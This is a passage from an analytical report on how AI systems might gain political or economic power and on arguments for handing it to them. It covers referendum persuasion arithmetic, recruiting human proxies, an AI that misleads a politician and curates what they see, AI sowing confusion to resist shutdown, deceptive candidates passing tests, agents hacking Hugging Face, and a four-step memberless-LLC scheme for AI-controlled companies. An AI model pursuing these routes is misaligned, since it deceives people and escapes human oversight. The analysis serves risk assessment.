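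Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had about 500 people in each group and could measure the difference between two groups to within about 2.4 points, which would be enough to detect a 6-point effect on the same day. Measuring a remaining effect of about 2 points to within 1 point would take nearly 3,000 people in each group, so a follow-up of the original size could easily miss a small but lasting change.

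## Working out how much persuasion a transfer of power needs

An AI that shifts opinion by 13 points could decide a close referendum, but it would almost never win one if its side started well behind. Persuading a council or a chief executive takes far fewer conversations than persuading an electorate, and a leader who has learned to rely on an AI may hand it control without anyone arguing for the transfer.

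### The arithmetic of a referendum

Suppose a city holds a referendum on letting an AI agent award all its contracts. A rough forecast of the result is:

new support = starting support + (share of voters reached × shift among those reached × share of the shift that lasts until the vote)

| Starting support | Voters reached | Shift among them | Share that lasts | New support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
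| 37% | 100% | 13 points | 100% | 50.0% |
| 37% | 20% | 13 points | 50% | 38.3% |
| 37% | 60% | 6 points | 50% | 38.8% |
| 45% | 80% | 13 points | 50% | 50.2% |
| 48% | 35% | 13 points | 50% | 50.3% |

All the inputs are assumptions. The 37% starting point is the share of people in the CIP survey who rated AI's decisions above their representatives'. It is generous, because far fewer wanted an AI to decide. The shifts, 13 points for an agent that hides its interest and 6 for one that argues openly, are guesses based on the persuasion trials.

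In the first row, the AI talks to every voter, nobody's opinion drifts back, and the result is still a tie. In the second row, it reaches a fifth of voters, half the shift lasts, and support rises by only 1.3 points. If half the shift lasts, a campaign that starts below 43.5% can't win even by reaching everyone, while one that starts at 48% needs to reach only about a third of voters. Half is probably optimistic for a conversation a month before the vote, because less than half of the shift lasted a month in the trials.

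AI may change how many people a campaign reaches more than how far it shifts each person's opinion. In a city with 500,000 voters, talking to 20% of them for 14 minutes each would take human canvassers about 23,000 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work for one person. An AI could hold all those conversations in an evening if 100,000 people agreed to talk to it. But the people who agreed would probably like AI more than the average voter does, so many of them would have voted for the transfer anyway.

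### From ratings to votes

The formula equates a 13-point rise on a 100-point attitude scale with 13 more yes votes per 100 people. If ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, the same shift would raise the share of people with ratings above 50 from 37% to about 54%, enough to win. But if most opponents started near zero, as the British answers on AI decision-making suggest, the shift would produce far fewer new supporters. A forecaster should therefore ask for the whole distribution of ratings or, better still, the change in the share who would vote yes.

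A rating above 50 also doesn't mean that someone will vote for the plan. They may mildly agree with it in a survey and then stay at home, or vote no after hearing how hard it would be to undo.

Turnout could help the agent more than persuasion does, and AI was better at getting sympathisers to sign petitions than at recruiting opponents. If 90% of supporters voted and only 50% of opponents did, the 37% would become 51% of the votes cast without anyone changing their mind. To win a majority, supporters would have to turn out at more than 1.7 times the rate of opponents. That is a very large gap for a well-publicised referendum, but low-turnout local votes can come closer to it.

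### Veto players and rival persuaders

Many transfers of power need more than a majority of voters. They also need the consent of veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before a decision takes effect. The United States Constitution has many of them. Congress can propose an amendment only if two-thirds of each house agree, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Then 38 of the 50 states have to ratify it, so 13 states can block an amendment that most Americans want. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992, more than 200 years after Congress proposed it.

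If each state independently had a 60% chance of ratifying an amendment, the chance of reaching the required 38 states would be only 1.3%. States influence one another and respond to the same national events, so the real chance could be much higher. Still, an AI that needed an amendment would have to persuade legislators in many states where it had few supporters, and extra supporters in California would not make up for that.

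Veto players also protect whatever is already in place. Overriding a presidential veto takes the same 67 senators and 290 representatives, and 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that support in Congress for tough AI rules is below that level. Veto players can't block a handover that requires no new law, however. For example, a president could start following an AI's advice on every question without anyone's consent.

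Opponents will campaign too, so the formula has to subtract their effect. Suppose the AI reaches 40% of voters and shifts them by 13 points, while human opponents reach 60% and shift them by 8 points the other way. If half of each shift lasts, the AI gains 2.6 points and loses 2.4, for a net gain of 0.2 points. Subtracting the two effects is only a guess, because the trials did not include an opposing campaign.

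### Winning over a few officeholders

The city's nine councillors could give the agent the final say by an ordinary majority of five. If two already favour the plan, the agent needs three of the other seven. If each of the seven independently had a 48% chance of being persuaded, the same rate as for people who opposed a policy in the trials against expert humans, the agent would persuade at least three of them 74% of the time. If each had a 24% chance, it would succeed 22% of the time, and if each had a 10% chance, less than 3% of the time.

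The figure for councillors is probably much nearer 10% than 48%. Participants in the trials had no reputation to protect and nothing to lose by agreeing, while a councillor has to defend the vote to residents and would be giving up some of their own power. There are fewer people to persuade, but each hears far more opposing argument, from colleagues, officials and losing bidders over several weeks.

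Human campaigners can use this route too. ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of extinction from superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. By February 2026, over 100 had backed its campaign statement, according to *what we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026). So ordinary people can win over lawmakers in person. But it took the group 17 months to get fewer than a tenth of the members of both Houses to support a non-binding statement.

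In a company, persuading one person may be enough to transfer power. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious targets, because they expect AI to turn out well and are likely to favour something they helped to create. Their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to a huge number of people, so an AI would gain far more by persuading one of these executives than by persuading a mayor. The essay offers no evidence that these executives are unusually easy to persuade, and they might be harder to persuade because they see more of their models' failures than most people do.

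### The market for power and human proxies

The essay grew out of a conversation in which a friend of the writer argued that the market for power is mostly efficient. A financial market is efficient if prices already reflect what people know, so nobody can easily beat it. By analogy, if there were an easy way to gain power, ambitious people would already be using it and their rivals would have learned to block it. The friend added that society reacts to new tricks, whereas a computer that is working normally can be hacked suddenly.

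The writer replied that some people have nevertheless taken over countries, and that an AI could pick several promising humans as proxies and help them do the same. Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon had to work within the politics of their time, but the writer thought they still had more than enough power for an AI's purposes. Luck played a part in their rise, but an AI could wait for a crisis or help cause one. It could also start with many proxies and concentrate on those who made progress.

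The essay argues that dictators succeed partly by design, on the evidence that a conscious hunger for power is rare in the population but common among dictators. That may be true, but it doesn't show that any given attempt is likely to work. If one adult in 10,000 has such ambitions, a country with 50 million adults has 5,000 of them competing for one position. Even if every ruler came from this group, each member's chance would average one in 5,000.

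Backing many proxies helps only if they succeed or fail independently. If 100 proxies each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. But suppose each also had an independent 5% chance of being caught, and that one exposure would alert everybody. The AI would then avoid exposure only 0.6% of the time. The efficient-market argument is strongest here, because people would start looking for AI-backed candidates after finding the first one.

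The argument is weaker when the AI can do something new and its rivals can't. In the comments on the essay, one reader expected persuasive AI to let more people compete for power and to spread it more evenly. Another replied that the few people who own the machines might keep the advantage for themselves. Tom Davidson raised a similar worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that a tiny group could seize a country using AI that beats the best humans at persuasion and political strategy. In that case the humans would be using the AI, but outsiders may find it hard to tell who is acting for whom.

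A human proxy who wins office may also stop obeying the AI, because someone who commands an army has less need of the AI that wrote their speeches. To keep control, the AI would have to stay useful or have some other hold over the proxy.

### Attachment and confusion as sources of allies

The essay treats emotional attachment to chatbots as proof that AI can already recruit people. It cites "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that occur alongside heavy chatbot use, and says that some of the people affected damage their lives to serve an AI persona. But it gives no count of such cases, and it acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Some were presumably unwell before they started using chatbots.

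Attachment would matter far more for recruiting proxies than for winning a referendum. If one in 100,000 of a billion users became devoted to a chatbot, it would have 10,000 followers worldwide, far too few to change a national vote but enough to include a few capable helpers. One commenter imagined a likeable AI that brings together young engineers and security experts, who then choose to work for it. The same commenter's impression, which was not based on a survey, was that most people declaring love for a chatbot seemed to be older and about four-fifths were women, so the most useful recruits may be among the hardest to get.

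People can also be devoted to a chatbot without being loyal to a shared plan. Ten thousand people who each love their own version of a chatbot may want different things, much as fans of the same singer vote for different parties. Another commenter pointed out that cult leaders such as Charles Manson used drugs, social pressure and control over people's lives as well as words. A chatbot has fewer of these methods unless it finds humans to supply them.

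Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI systems to have political advantages over people. Christiano and Wiblin list politics and persuasion, along with hacking, robots and new weapons, among the advantages covered in his November 2026 lectures in Toronto. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, people in the street might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports the concern that getting enough people to agree to a shutdown could be hard.

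Causing this kind of confusion takes less persuasion than winning a referendum. To keep a sympathetic president's veto in place, an AI would need only 34 of 100 senators to withhold their votes, and some might do so because they were unsure what was happening. However, Christiano was describing AI systems that take over against people's wishes, and he called any probability for that a subjective opinion. The lectures give reason to take political manipulation seriously, but they contain no estimate of how often people would hand over power by choice.

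### Rulers who were voted into power

The rulers in *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* are useful analogies for persuasion only if people gave them power willingly. The best-known votes differ in how willing the voters were.

| Vote | Official result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1800: a constitution with Napoleon as First Consul | 3,011,007 to 1,562 | Napoleon had taken power in a coup in November 1799 |
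| France, 1848: Louis-Napoleon for president | About 74% of the vote | A contested election |
| France, 1851: power for Louis-Napoleon to write a constitution | About 7.4 million to 0.6 million | Louis-Napoleon had dissolved parliament in a coup that month |
| Germany, 1933: the Enabling Act | 444 to 94 in parliament | Hitler was already chancellor, and the police had arrested many opponents |

Napoleon's plebiscite approved a government that was already running the country. Voters signed open registers, so anyone could see who had voted no, and Napoleon's brother Lucien, the interior minister, roughly doubled the yes vote before publishing it. Later plebiscites made Napoleon consul for life and then emperor by similarly lopsided margins. None of these votes shows that a campaign persuaded the French to give power to someone who didn't already have it.

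The case of Louis-Napoleon, the emperor's nephew, supports the essay much better. In 1848 he had a famous name, made promises to almost everybody, and won a real contest by a landslide. But the presidency was limited to a single four-year term. In July 1851 parliament voted 446 to 278 to revise the constitution, which could have allowed him a second term, but the vote fell short of the three-quarters required. Because the revision had failed, Louis-Napoleon used the army to stay in power. The authorities arrested roughly 27,000 people in the crackdown around the plebiscite that followed.

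Germany's Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. To pass, it needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The Communist members were under arrest, in hiding or abroad, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in and around the building during the vote. The 444 votes in favour were more than two-thirds of all 647 seats, so the act would have passed even if every absent member had voted against it. But the choice wasn't free, because some who voted yes feared what would happen if they refused. Others believed Hitler's promises to respect the churches and the courts.

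Hitler reached office by winning over a few people. The Nazis got 33% of the vote in November 1932, the last free national election. Two months later, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor at the urging of a small group of conservatives led by Franz von Papen, who thought they could control him. The most relevant point for assessing an AI handover may be that these people gave Hitler office willingly and overestimated how easily they could take it back.

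Lenin and Stalin fit the essay's argument less well. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly in 1917 and shut the assembly down after one day. Stalin rose by controlling appointments inside the party and never won a contested national election. Persuasion helped all these rulers gain followers, but none of them got unlimited power from a free popular vote. An AI's proxy would likewise need soldiers and police who obeyed, so it matters whether the office being offered controls any.

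### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

Leaders might hand over authority simply because following an AI's advice works. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician who once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician believes it, partly because of the AI's record and partly because staff, a think tank and letters from constituents all seem to agree, though most of that agreement comes from the same AI.

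Persuasive skill plays only a small part in this account. The writer thinks leaders will trust the AI because trusting it has worked well before, because people around them trust it, and because it chooses which documents they see. Leaders who insist on checking everything will be slower and may lose to rivals who don't. The AI may not have to lie, since it can highlight some evidence and leave out the rest.

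A simple example shows why an AI's overall record is not enough to justify deferring to it. Suppose a mayor makes 200 decisions a year and gets 80% of them right alone, while the AI gets 95% right. Following the AI every time gives 190 good decisions instead of 160. If the AI deliberately misled the mayor twice, those two cases would be hidden among its ten bad decisions, and the mayor would still do better by deferring. But if one of the two were about the AI's own powers, deferring could leave the mayor worse off, because that decision could do more harm than all the others do good. The mayor should therefore judge the AI's record on routine matters separately from its record on decisions that affect who is in control.

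A commenter objected that human technical advisers also have biases and exaggerate threats in their own fields, yet democracies have survived. The writer replied that politicians with human advisers still did most of the important thinking themselves and heard from people who disagreed, and that an AI that summarises every document and conversation could change both. They eventually largely agreed that the temptation to defer to very capable AI would be strong, though the commenter still thought it odd to call this persuasion.

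Rival AIs could expose a false claim, but only if they are inclined to and someone has arranged for them to check each other's work. Even then, a leader who sees two trusted systems disagree may pick a favourite or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch. Human scrutiny does sometimes work. Another commenter pointed to a British police force that banned Israeli football fans from a match, citing an earlier visit by the team. An AI had invented the visit. Others discovered the error, and the local police chief resigned.

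A city whose council takes an AI's advice on contracts could test whether the AI is persuading councillors or they are simply deferring to it. The AI would name its preferred bidder for every contract but give its reasons for only a random half. If councillors followed the recommendations without reasons as often as those with them, the AI's arguments would be making little difference, and hearing opposing arguments would probably not help much. Independent checks of how the contracts turned out would be more useful, as would a rule that the AI gives no advice on its own powers.

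## Weighing the arguments for and against handing over on purpose

Some people, after careful thought and without being manipulated, would give AI systems political power because they expect well-designed AI to govern better than humans. Their case depends on being able to check an AI's character before giving it power, which nobody can yet do reliably. Even committed supporters set conditions that today's AI agents do not meet.

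### Handoverism and successionism

The blogger Scott Alexander defended handing over power on purpose in October 2026, beginning by distinguishing two views that critics often treat as one. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as the rulers of Earth, even if people die or lose out as a result. Handoverism is the view that people should put their own interests first, but that control by aligned AI systems, whose goals match what people intended, may serve those interests well. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

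The two differ in what a supporter would want if AI rule turned out badly for people. A handoverist would want the power back. Some proposals fall in between. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions, partly for the sake of digital minds (conscious software that might vastly outnumber humans). People could keep the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe. This would provide well for humans without putting them first.

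Alexander's main argument is that government is a service. On this liberal view, the state exists to help individuals pursue their own goals by keeping order, redistributing money and getting people to cooperate. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would use robots, and Alexander sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. Alexander regards the objection that the leader should be "one of us" as nationalist thinking.

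The comparison works less well for lawmaking than for rubbish collection. Residents broadly agree on what a good rubbish collector does, so they can compare a robot's record with a human's. A legislature also has to choose its aims. An AI agent may know the cheapest way to build a road or a library, but that doesn't settle which one residents should get when their city saves $12 million on its contracts.

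### From AI soldiers to AI representatives

Alexander's proposals range from weak to strong, and the weakest is about the army. Rulers have always needed soldiers and workers to cooperate, and AI could remove that need, as Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also warns in *These Parchment Barriers*. A president whom AI soldiers obeyed could stage a coup, and even if the soldiers needed orders from several officials at once, those officials could stage one together. Alexander would therefore make the soldiers loyal to democracy, so that they would refuse an illegal order from anyone.

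This already hands over real authority, because in a disputed election the AI soldiers' own judgement of what democracy requires would decide the outcome. Alexander replies that countries already depend on the beliefs of human soldiers in this way. But a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, which is less likely with human soldiers because they disagree with one another.

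A stronger proposal is to let an AI run for president, which in the United States would require a constitutional amendment. Alexander fears that future elections will reward ruthless candidates who use AI to write extremely effective propaganda, and that voters may then prefer an honest AI to any human candidate.

The proposal for a parliament in which every citizen has an AI representative is stronger still. The AI would learn its citizen's views from essays, a questionnaire or the name of a favourite commentator. It would then negotiate with the other AIs and vote as the citizen would if they had more knowledge and thousands of spare hours. The citizen could overrule it at any time. Alexander presents this as a way around a trade-off: elected politicians may be corrupt or out of touch, but voters in referendums rarely have time to notice that a measure with an appealing title mostly pays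 an interest group. The proposal also deals with part of the problem about aims, since each AI starts from what its citizen wants.

People would still need to check their AI representatives. Suppose an AI misrepresents its citizen on 5% of votes. A citizen who studied 20 randomly chosen votes would come across at least one error 64% of the time, but might not recognise it, because an AI may also vote differently from its citizen when it knows more. Citizens would do better to pool their checks. If 1,000 people with AIs from the same company each studied 20 votes, they would find about 1,000 errors and could see whether those errors favoured a particular party or the company itself.

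### A candidate who is better on every measure

To test the objections to an AI president, Alexander imagines an election between four well-known American politicians and Claude 10, a perfectly aligned future version of Anthropic's chatbot. Claude 10 is smarter than its rivals, cannot lie and wants only to serve the public. It asks for advice when it doesn't know enough about an issue, and its policies are closer to the reader's own than any other candidate's are. Alexander asks readers whether they would vote for it, and discourages them from avoiding the question by assuming it will turn out to be evil.

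Anyone who accepts the whole description has little reason to refuse, unless they think only people should govern people. However, voters cannot check all of it directly. They can test the candidate's knowledge and read its policies, but they can only infer from its behaviour that it has no hidden aims. An AI that was hiding its aims until it took office could have the same record.

The larger the possible loss from electing an AI is relative to the possible gain, the surer voters need to be that it is what it appears to be. Let p be the probability that it is, G the gain from electing it if so, compared with the best human candidate, and L the loss if not. Voting for it makes sense only if pG > (1 − p)L, which means that p has to exceed L / (L + G). If the loss would be 99 times the gain, voters need to be more than 99% sure.

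Tests can provide that confidence only if deceptive candidates often fail them. Suppose voters start out 90% sure and a genuine candidate always passes.

| Deceptive candidates that would pass | Voters' confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 90% |

In the bottom row, a deceptive candidate always recognises a test and behaves well, so voters would learn nothing from even a thousand passes. Voters therefore need to know how often tests catch a deceptive AI, which they can't learn from a long clean record.

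Voters can't see inside a human candidate's mind either, and an AI is in some ways easier to examine, because researchers can put the same model through thousands of simulated crises and study its internal workings. But voters have centuries of evidence about how human politicians go wrong, and none about AI presidents. Current AI agents don't inspire much confidence. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI, in July 2026. The agents were not being tested for political office, but the incident shows that a leading developer could not keep its own agents within limits.

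If voters can't verify an AI's character, they can still reduce L, the loss from a bad agent. A city that gives an agent a one-year trial on small contracts, with the right to cancel, might lose about as much from a bad agent as it would gain from a good one. It would then need to be only slightly more than 50% sure that the agent is good. L is much larger if the grant is irrevocable or the office controls an army. The most dangerous combination of Alexander's proposals would be an AI president and AI soldiers from the same developer, because one hidden flaw could affect both and leave nobody able to remove the president.

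### Letting AI revise its own morality

Bentham's Bulldog goes further than electing an AI president and would let AI settle difficult moral questions, even where its answers differ from what most people now believe. The essay gives three reasons for handing over. Designers can aim to make AI virtuous, whereas humans evolved without any such aim. AI will probably become far more intelligent than people. And during very rapid technological progress, some decisions may be needed faster than any human can make them.

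The argument for moral reflection is that nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, so ours is probably making serious mistakes too, and people might one day ignore the suffering of digital minds on an enormous scale. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible one, and that an unguided future would have less than 10% of the compromise's value. If so, leaving humans in charge could lose more than 99% of the possible value.

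These are guesses about quantities that nobody knows how to measure. Large stakes also don't favour AI unless it is more likely than people to get the answers right, because a mistaken AI with control of galaxies would do damage on the same scale. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the need for assurance and sets six conditions for a full handover:

- strong evidence that the AI is not secretly scheming
- skill at philosophy, perhaps judged by professional philosophers
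- willingness to change its values in response to good arguments
- preferences that are otherwise stable
- intelligence far above the human level
- a good record on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then a period in which humans and AI make the big decisions together

Today's models fail the fourth condition. Bentham's Bulldog would probably prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job, but says it is not.

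The third condition makes verification harder, because an AI that stays free to revise its values after taking power may end up with values that nobody tested. Voters would have to trust the way it changes its mind, and expert opinion may not help them much. Philosophers could judge whether the AI argues well, but they still disagree about many of the conclusions it might reach.

To prevent a power grab by whoever builds the AI, Bentham's Bulldog suggests handing power to models from several companies, on the condition that they reach some consensus. That would protect against a bias built in by one company, but not against a flaw that rival models share, such as the one found in the Japanese voting-advice test.

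### Legitimacy against competence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects rule by AI even if it would be more competent. He wrote on X in November 2026 that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He argued that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts that it does, but thinks people should reject autocracy even if it does, and he applies the same reasoning to government by AI.

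This challenges Alexander's premise that government is only a service. Citizens care about results, as customers do, but they also have a claim to take part in governing. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this claim has limits, since people already hand decisions to elected representatives, stop children from voting and leave the choice of cancer treatments to experts. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up and get the vote, so these examples support delegation that people can take back much better than they support a permanent handover.

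Amodei and Alexander disagree most clearly about an AI president whom voters freely elect and can vote out. This president would be as legitimate as a human one if self-determination means choosing who decides. But if self-determination requires people to make the important decisions themselves, even a very popular AI president would violate it. Amodei seems to hold the stricter view, since he calls turning over governance to AI a bad idea without making an exception for elections.

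Amodei is more relaxed about specific tasks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei thinks letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write whole programs is clearly desirable in many cases, though he might slow some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from building more powerful AI on its own. Awarding a city's contracts is harder to classify, because it is both a purchasing task and a decision about who gets public money. Amodei's distinction would probably allow an agent that applies the council's criteria under an official who answers for the result, but probably not one that sets the criteria itself.

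Some critics think Amodei asks for too little democracy. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted to build machines that could replace human workers, so asking the public how those machines should behave comes too late. The article also quotes a February interview in which Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should act. He said he would not do it yet because legislatures are so slow. This is a much smaller question than who should govern, but in this case he did put speed ahead of public input.

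### Plans for keeping people in control

In the essay *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes a widespread but seldom stated expectation in the AI industry that humans will stop directing the world. The Crimson reports that Ball thinks people share this expectation because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it would be good. Ball detests the idea. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has also disavowed it, so the consensus is not universal even among people who work on AI safety.

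As evidence against inevitability, Ball says that people who believed in it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. That is a fair point about timing, but people can keep their jobs while losing real authority, like the purchasing officer who approves an AI's rankings without reading them. Ball also admits that the argument could fail if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people.

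The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with Ball's aim but finds the justification weak. According to the Salient, Ball argues that people should keep directing civilisation because they built it. Someone who favours handing power to AI could accept that people own what they built and point out that owners often hire managers. To answer that, Ball would need to explain why governing is valuable in itself, and the Salient thinks Ball does not.

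The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, is more specific about how people could stay in charge. In Barak's plan, people would use AI to monitor other AI, keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, and use that lead to keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. The plan works only if monitoring improves at least as fast as dangerous abilities do. Barak expects monitoring to fall behind on the current path, so progress would need a speed limit, but Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

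OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and relaxing the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI reasons that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The company suggests defining the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

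Such a limit could make a seizure of power less likely, but it wouldn't stop people from delegating. A council could give the final say to an AI far below any threshold OpenAI has in mind.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to handing power to AI. He says most of them know the public doesn't want this, but they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a future AI, will work out the details. He considers every other plan he has seen worse or too unstable to last, and concludes that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI.

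Barak and OpenAI offer more detail than this criticism suggests, but both of their plans require rival developers to accept limits, and neither includes a way to make them do so. Mowshowitz is therefore right that no plan is ready to use, although that doesn't show that none could work. The lack of a ready plan also gives voters no reason to favour a handover. It mainly makes a handover without a vote more likely.

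### What people close to the technology want

The best-known claim that insiders want a handover comes from an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who described a consensus among "some employees", and it did not say how many. The headline replaced "some decision-making power" with "free will", a much bigger claim. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

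Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, and most of them turn out to be about something other than government.

| Original source | What Amodei would let AI do, or thought it might do |
|---|---|
| New York Times interview, February 2026 | Make life-critical and safety-critical decisions |
| CBS interview, February 2026 | Control weapons without a human, if enemies do so first |
| Interview, November 2024 | Lead scientific research and give people orders |
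| His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Distribute economic resources, in one possible future |

The last remark comes closest to a handover of economic power, but Amodei offered it as one possibility, in which the AI's judgements might be based on human values. Autonomous weapons would give AI control over force but not over policy. Mills also mentions an Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full company approval. The slide shows that somebody at Anthropic was thinking about a handover, but not that the company planned one.

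Teslo said she told a New York Times reporter writing about handoverism that many people who build AI feel helpless, and that some would like an outside force to stop them because they don't think they can stop on their own. Someone who expects and dreads a handover has not agreed to one, but may do little to prevent it.

The only figure for support among insiders also comes from Teslo. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, with an even higher share inside AI companies. This is one person's estimate for a group with no clear membership, so the true share could easily be half as large. If the estimate is even roughly right, insiders are much keener on a handover than the American public was in the Blue Rose poll. But the two results are not directly comparable, because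 supporters of a handover usually have a future, well-tested AI in mind.

Public statements by executives help very little in weighing these arguments. Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial that Anthropic supports a handover, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. The company had a reason to deny supporting one whatever its leaders believed, because a handover is unpopular and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week earlier. Rivals had a reason to associate Anthropic with the idea. Amodei accused them of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

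People inside AI companies are too few to affect an election, so a forecast about voters should rely on surveys of the public. But they decide how much of their companies' work and judgement to leave to AI. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants the government to receive reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated. Those reports would be better evidence of how willing insiders are to hand over to AI than anything their chief executives have posted.

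## Checking whether laws and institutions would restrain a ruthless agent

A ruthless agent obeys rules only when doing so serves its own goal. Today's law would bar it from most public offices and from owning property in its own name, but does much less to stop it from acting through people and companies. The threat of punishment could still restrain the agent if someone was likely to catch it and could take away something it needed. Catching and punishing it depends on officials who do their jobs honestly, and AI agents may replace some of them.

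### What the law lets an AI hold

An AI cannot lawfully become president of the United States or sit in Congress. The Constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35, and members of Congress to be citizens above a minimum age. Company law often has a similar rule. Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. Kazakhstan's financial regulator took a similar view of the AI on the state fund's board.

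These rules cover only formal authority. A human director in Delaware can follow an AI's recommendations in every vote, although shareholders might sue a director who never thought about them.

For economic power, legal personhood matters more. It is the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue or be sued, which companies have but AI systems do not. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that legislatures in at least nine states had introduced or passed measures to prevent AI systems from gaining legal personhood.

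| State | What the measure does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bars personhood for AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of a person | Passed the legislature in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would bar personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
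| Ohio | Would also bar AI from owning property or leading a business | Pending in June 2026 |

JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's bill had passed the legislature by 20 April, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June.

The sponsors have different reasons. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that the Ohio bill's sponsor wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming their AI. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that an AI's users would be liable under the bill, and the AI itself could not be. The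 bill had its first committee hearings in autumn 2025 and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026.

The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently while research on AI cognition is still coming out. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for the legal rights of animals, sued over Utah's law in January 2025 because the law takes the question away from the courts.

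None of these laws would stop a ruthless agent from looking for human help. Without legal personhood, it cannot sue over a broken contract or own what it earns, so it needs a person or company to do both for it. Kolt points out in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that websites such as Rent-A-Human already let AI agents hire people to act for them.

### Companies without human members

In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how software might get most of the benefits of personhood under existing American law. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners, called members, are not personally responsible for its debts. It has four steps:

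1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which commits the company to do whatever the software decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person leaves, so the company has no members.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, but nobody inside it can overrule the software.

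The most obvious objection is that the model law many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thought the operating agreement might override this rule, or that two companies might each become the other's only member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected that reading of the law in 2018. A judge might well agree with Scherer, because legislators did not write these laws to create companies that no human controls. The scheme appears to be untested in court.

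Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method could work and warned that it would be dangerous. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to send to prison is the biggest advantage. They could also hide that software controlled them, because American states often do not know who controls the companies they register. If one state banned them, they could move to another, and states that compete for registration fees would have little reason to turn them away.

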